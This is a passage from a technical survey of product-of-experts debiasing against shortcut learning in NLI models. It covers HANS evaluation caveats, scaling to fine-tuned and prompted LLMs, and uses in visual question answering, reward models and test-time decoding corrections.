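HANS offers some protection against overcorrection because half its pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "non-entailment" scores only 50%. But the even split also gives the two labels equal weight in overall accuracy, so a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiment, PoE raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 29.3% to 62.2% and lowered it on entailments from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose by three points.

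With those figures, PoE improves overall accuracy only if at least 45% of full-overlap pairs are non-entailments. McCoy and colleagues found that only about 11% of such pairs in the MNLI training data are. If HANS had the same proportions, PoE would have lowered overall accuracy from 91% to 71%. HANS's even split is reasonable for testing whether a model understands the sentences, but the resulting score is a poor guide to accuracy in an application where most such pairs are entailments.

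HANS's templates also cover only a few sentence structures, so a large gain may reflect a change in how the model handles just those structures.

The hard sets consist of natural sentences, but they depend on the errors of one classifier, fastText. Because fastText got every example wrong, a model that avoided fastText's label and guessed between the other two would score 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The hard sets therefore reverse the shortcut instead of making it uninformative. FEVER-Symmetric doesn't have this problem, because each claim appears equally often with each label.

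FastText is also unreliable for identifying which examples contain hypothesis cues. It reached about 52% accuracy on mismatched MNLI data, while a hypothesis-only RoBERTa reached 60.4% in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. Some of the "hard" examples must therefore contain cues that a stronger model can use.

Scores on a hard set also need to be read together with scores on the easy examples that fastText got right, because a model can improve on the first and get worse on the second. The easy examples make up about 67% of the SNLI test set, so accuracy on them can be estimated from the published scores. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, PoE with InferSent gained 4.8 points on hard examples but lost about 8 on easy ones. With BERT, it gained 1.6 and lost about 1.4. These losses may be acceptable in exchange for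 robustness.

### What a sound evaluation would include

Challenge sets are still useful for detecting a particular shortcut, as they were designed to do. Clark and colleagues pointed out that training on similar examples would easily solve some of them, so the aim is to find out whether knowledge of a general flaw can improve a model without such examples, not just to get a high score. A claim of broader robustness needs several kinds of evidence.

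An evaluation should test one trained model, with the same settings throughout, on ordinary data, on the targeted shortcut and on shortcuts that the biased model was not designed to capture. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends covering different types and degrees of shift. For word overlap, the tests would include low-overlap entailments as well as HANS. The evaluation should report results separately for each label, because an average can hide a gain on one label and a loss on another.

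Researchers should choose the settings using data that plays no part in the final test. Clark and colleagues suggest one option, a development set with a related but different shift. If researchers tune the debiased model on a target dataset, they should tune the ordinary model just as carefully. On HANS, it would be useful to compare the debiased model with an ordinary model that predicts entailment only above a higher probability threshold. If the ordinary model does as well, debiasing has changed how often the model predicts entailment without making it better at telling the labels apart.

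Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting how much of the variance comes from results on different examples changing together, and building test sets with more varied sentences.

Finally, researchers should check directly whether a model has switched to another shortcut. Ravichander and colleagues' approach works when the shortcut is known and can be varied independently of the label. For unknown shortcuts, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose candidates as rules that a program can check, such as whether certain words occur in a text. It then tests whether the classifier's predictions depend on each rule before any debiasing begins. Repeating this search on the debiased model could reveal shortcuts it now uses instead of the original one.

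## Does the method carry over to larger models and other tasks?

Large language models fine-tuned on MNLI still depend heavily on word overlap, but no known study has tested PoE training against NLI shortcuts on a model with a billion parameters or more. Researchers have used PoE's arithmetic in visual question answering, reward models and text generation, though in text generation they use it to correct a trained model's outputs rather than to train the model.

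### Fine-tuned models with billions of parameters

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both roughly 70 times the size of BERT-base, on 1,000 MNLI examples. The models reached about 92% on MNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, but got fewer than half of HANS non-entailments right. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained smaller models on almost all of MNLI and found the same pattern. The next table combines the two sets of results. The entailment figures for Alavi's models are calculated from the other two columns, using the fact that HANS has equal numbers of both labels.

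| Model | MNLI training data | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Nearly all | 98.0% | 20.0% | 59.0% |
| BERT-base, PoE with overlap features | Nearly all | 81.1% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Nearly all | 99.8% | 54.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Nearly all | 99.0% | 36.4% | 67.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1,000 examples | 99.9% | 39.2% | 69.6% |
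| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,000 examples | 99.2% | 45.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | None | 75.5% | 88.9% | 82.2% |

DeBERTa-v3-base, which is not much larger than BERT-base, did better on non-entailments than both the fine-tuned 7B and 8B models. The comparison is unfair to the larger models because they had so little training data. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, a random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs would contain about six with full word overlap, and on average fewer than one that breaks the overlap rule, so the models had almost no evidence against the shortcut.

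Gao and colleagues tried to supply that evidence in words. They wrote one instruction that tells the model to use the full meaning of both sentences and another that tells it to follow word overlap. Their loss is

$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - 0.1\,L_-),$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary loss, and $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the losses on the correct answer after the good and the bad instruction. Training makes the correct answer more likely after the first and less likely after the second, so a written description of the shortcut takes the place of a biased model. Accuracy on HANS non-entailments rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for LLaMA and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen, with almost no change on MNLI. Both models still got about half of these pairs wrong.

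PoE itself still works on BERT. In Alavi's experiments, PoE with a biased model built from overlap features raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 10.8 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.3. With a weak learner as the biased model, accuracy on HANS rose by only 0.8 points, compared with six in Sanh and colleagues' experiments. *UNMASK* also used PoE as a baseline, but only with BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, and the April 2026 study of reweighting on SNLI used ELECTRA-small, which is even smaller. The largest main model in the PoE experiments described earlier is DeBERTa-large, with about 400 million parameters, and Ravichander and colleagues tested it only on artificial tasks.

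The PoE loss could be applied unchanged to a larger model that outputs one logit per label. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, put a classification head on Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned this kind of model on MNLI. How well PoE would work at that scale is hard to predict. A larger model has learned more about language, so it may more easily replace the shortcut with something better. But it may also be better at detecting when the biased model is wrong, and could then learn to cancel the biased model's predictions, as Clark and colleagues' model did on their Dependent data.

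Large models can also help debias small ones, as GPT-4o does in CURE. Alavi had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite MNLI pairs without changing their labels, then trained BERT on the rewrites. This raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%, a gain about half as large as PoE's, without lowering accuracy on MNLI. The gain was limited partly because at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailments with full word overlap, the kind of example that contradicts the shortcut.

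Alavi also asked the same language model to find the shortcuts by comparing pairs that BERT got wrong with pairs that BERT got right with high confidence. The language model proposed many differences in style and complexity but never word overlap, so someone building a biased model for PoE would still have needed to know about overlap in advance.

### Prompted models

Most people use large language models without fine-tuning them. They describe the task in a prompt, and the model writes an answer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), the NLI prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis and a question about how they are related, with an instruction to answer in one word. A variant of the prompt begins with five solved examples.

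Prompted models do much better on HANS than fine-tuned BERT. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82% for GPT-4o and 52% for BERT-base. GPT-4o also scored 91% on MNLI. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored almost the same as GPT-4o on HANS, but its errors differed from those of the fine-tuned models. It got 88.9% of non-entailments right and only about 75.5% of entailments, so it did not simply follow the overlap rule. On MNLI, it scored 73.8%, about 11 points below ordinary BERT. These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are not the current limit.

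A good score on HANS doesn't rule out other shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduced the Shortcut Suite, which takes three of its six shortcut tests from HANS and adds others, such as one that rewrites text in the style of the Bible. In Alavi's experiments, the prompted Qwen model scored 49.4% on its worst test in the suite, compared with 53.1% for ordinary BERT and 59.2% for BERT with PoE. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* found that eight large language models did better on new items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues. The models could not have memorized the new items, so the dataset's cues are a more likely explanation for the difference.

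Changing the prompt can produce the same misleading gains as debiasing. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with its text. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model predict non-entailment more often.

PoE training doesn't apply directly to a prompted model, for two reasons. First, there may be no labeled training set from which a biased model could learn the shortcut. The prompted model may have learned it from a huge and mostly unlabeled body of text, or from later training on many tasks at once. Five examples in a prompt are far too few to train a biased model.

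The second reason is the form of the output. A classifier chooses among three labels, while a language model chooses one token at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands. If the answer is a single word, researchers can compare the probabilities of the three label words and treat the model as a classifier. But if the model explains its reasoning first, a shortcut may influence the explanation before the model reaches the label, and correcting only the label would leave the explanation unchanged.

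Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers would avoid this problem, but rescaling the products so that they add up to one would require a sum over every possible text, just as Hinton's experts required a sum over every possible image. In practice, researchers multiply the probabilities of the next token and rescale after each one. This gives a different result from multiplying the probabilities of whole answers, because the rescaling factor depends on the text so far.

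### Visual question answering

Clark and colleagues also tested PoE on VQA-CP v2, a visual question-answering benchmark in which the usual answers differ between the training and test data. For questions beginning "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. The biased model receives only the question type, which is one of 65 categories based on the question's opening words.

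A question can have several acceptable answers, so the main model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each possible one. The product therefore has the two-label form

$$e_a = \sigma(m_a + w_a),$$

where $m_a$ and $w_a$ are the two models' logits for answer $a$. Sometimes the biased model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. The product would then be zero too, whatever the main model predicts, and the loss would be infinite if that answer were correct. Clark and colleagues prevented this by adding a small learned number to the biased model's probabilities.

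| Training | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18% |
| PoE | 39.93% |
| Reweighting | 40.06% |
| Adversarial training, two published versions | 41.17% and 42.33% |
| Learned mixing | 48.69% |
| Learned mixing with entropy penalty | 52.05% |

PoE gained less than a point, while learned mixing, in which the main model sets the biased model's weight for each input, gained 9.5 points. A likely reason is that the question type predicts the answer much better for some questions than for others. For "How many" questions, the biased model's top answer is 2. Learned mixing gave the biased model a weight of 5.61 on a question where 2 was correct and 0.17 on one where the answer was 17. PoE always uses a weight of 1, which would be far too low for the first question and too high for the second.

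The earlier cautions about VQA-CP apply here too. The 52.05% figure for learned mixing relies on an entropy penalty tuned on the test set, so 48.69% is a fairer figure.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If people often prefer the longer answer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may then learn to write too much.

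Choosing between two answers is a classification task with two labels, so PoE fits it well. An ordinary reward model gives answer $A$ a score $r_A$ and answer $B$ a score $r_B$, and predicts that people prefer $A$ with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. A biased model that knows only the lengths gives its own scores, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, and the product is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big((r_A - r_B) + (\ell_A - \ell_B)\big).$$

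Suppose the length model gives an 80% chance that people prefer the longer answer, and the main model is undecided. In ordinary training, the size of the gradient would be 0.5 whichever answer the person chose. With PoE, it falls to 0.2 if the person chose the longer answer and rises to 0.8 if they chose the shorter one. After training, developers keep only $r$.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues proposed this use of PoE in *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023). Their main expert learns what people want from an answer, while a biased expert captures length. They perturb the biased expert during training so that it learns less about meaning. They reported that the method improved language models regardless of answer length.

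Length can also be legitimate evidence, because a longer answer may be more complete. A product that removes everything length predicts would remove this evidence too, just as it removes useful evidence from word overlap in NLI. Length is unlikely to be the only shortcut. UNMASK found several interpretable shortcuts in RewardBench2, a collection of preference data, but did not go on to debias a reward model.

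### Correcting text as a model writes it

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, used a product of experts to make a model behave as if it did not know certain facts. Suppose an investor tests whether a language model can predict share prices in 2015. The model may have read about what happened afterward, which would make its predictions look better than they should. Retraining a large model on only older text would avoid this, but it would be extremely expensive.

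Their method, divergence decoding, leaves the large model unchanged and corrects its next-token probabilities with two small models. One small model, $p$, learns from the text to be forgotten, and the other, $q$, learns from text to be kept. If $P$ is the large model's probability for a token, the corrected probability is

$$\hat{Q} \propto P\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of logits, the method adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the small models' logits to those of the large model.

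For example, someone might ask which company a certain firm should buy. The large model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, favoring the first because it has memorized the actual deal. The small model that has learned about the deal gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the one that hasn't gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction divides the large model's first probability by 3 and doubles the other two. The results are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the second company becomes the most likely answer.

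Merchant and Levy used two 4B models to correct Gemma 3 27B. The correction significantly reduced the larger model's recall of memorized mergers, with almost no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also asked the model to choose airline stocks. Its choices depended less on the airlines' old reputations when they corrected it using reports on the airlines from 2014–2016 as the material to forget and reports from 2022–2024 as the material to keep.

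Running the two small models adds about 30% to the computation for each token. Merchant and Levy also tried much simpler models that predict each token from the previous two. These added almost no computation and still performed strongly on a standard test of unlearning.

The method is sensitive to formatting. If the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." but a small model assigns high probability to a ticker symbol there, the difference between the small models may be unrelated to the facts to be forgotten. The models also need the same vocabulary, because the formula compares their probabilities token by token.

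### Training with a product or correcting afterward

PoE training multiplies the main model's probabilities by the biased model's, whereas divergence decoding takes a model that has already learned the shortcut and divides its probabilities by the biased model's for each prediction at test time.

With unlimited data, PoE training would give the same answer as training an ordinary classifier and correcting its output afterwards. If the ordinary classifier has learned $P(k\mid x)$ exactly, dividing its output by $b_k$ and rescaling gives the best PoE main model.

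Test-time correction and PoE training differ when the ordinary model has not learned enough, because the correction can remove a shortcut's influence but can't add knowledge. Suppose the ordinary model relies entirely on word overlap and gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, exactly like the biased model. Dividing its probabilities by the biased model's and renormalizing gives each label one third, so the corrected model can only guess. PoE training would have strengthened the updates on examples where word overlap points to the wrong label, so the main model might have learned to use word order.

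A test-time correction doesn't require retraining the large model, and users can change its strength at any time. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning the small models took about five minutes, compared with about 20 for fine-tuning the larger models directly. But the small models have to run whenever the large one does.

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, considered both approaches for models that detect sarcasm in posts with text and an image. In their training data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often occur in sarcastic posts. Their test-time correction runs the model on the whole post, then on only the irrelevant parts of the image and only the irrelevant parts of the text, and subtracts:

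$$\tilde{p} = p_0 - \alpha\,p_{\text{image}} - \beta\,p_{\text{text}}.$$

This correction doesn't require a separate biased model, because the same model serves as the biased model when it receives only the misleading parts of the input. A similar correction could work for prompted NLI, with the hypothesis alone as the misleading part. However, each prediction takes three runs of the model instead of one.

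Subtracting probabilities gives a different result from dividing them. In the two-label example, subtracting the biased model's 0.90 and 0.10 from the ordinary model's 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.05 and −0.05, which can't be probabilities because one is negative. Applying softmax to these values would give the correct label 0.52, while division gives it 0.70. Wu and colleagues also considered using the subtraction in the training loss, but decided against it because it would be slow and numerically unstable. Instead, they trained the model to give a wrong label when it received only the misleading parts. This takes about as long as ordinary training and adds no computation to each prediction.

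Another method corrects a finished model's weights instead of its outputs. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on MNLI, QQP, FEVER and a set of online comments. They split the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into components and kept only the largest. This requires no biased model or further training. It narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that contradict it by 23% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. But for each model and dataset, they reported results for the cutoff that worked best on the evaluation data, so the gains are probably smaller when the best cutoff isn't known in advance.
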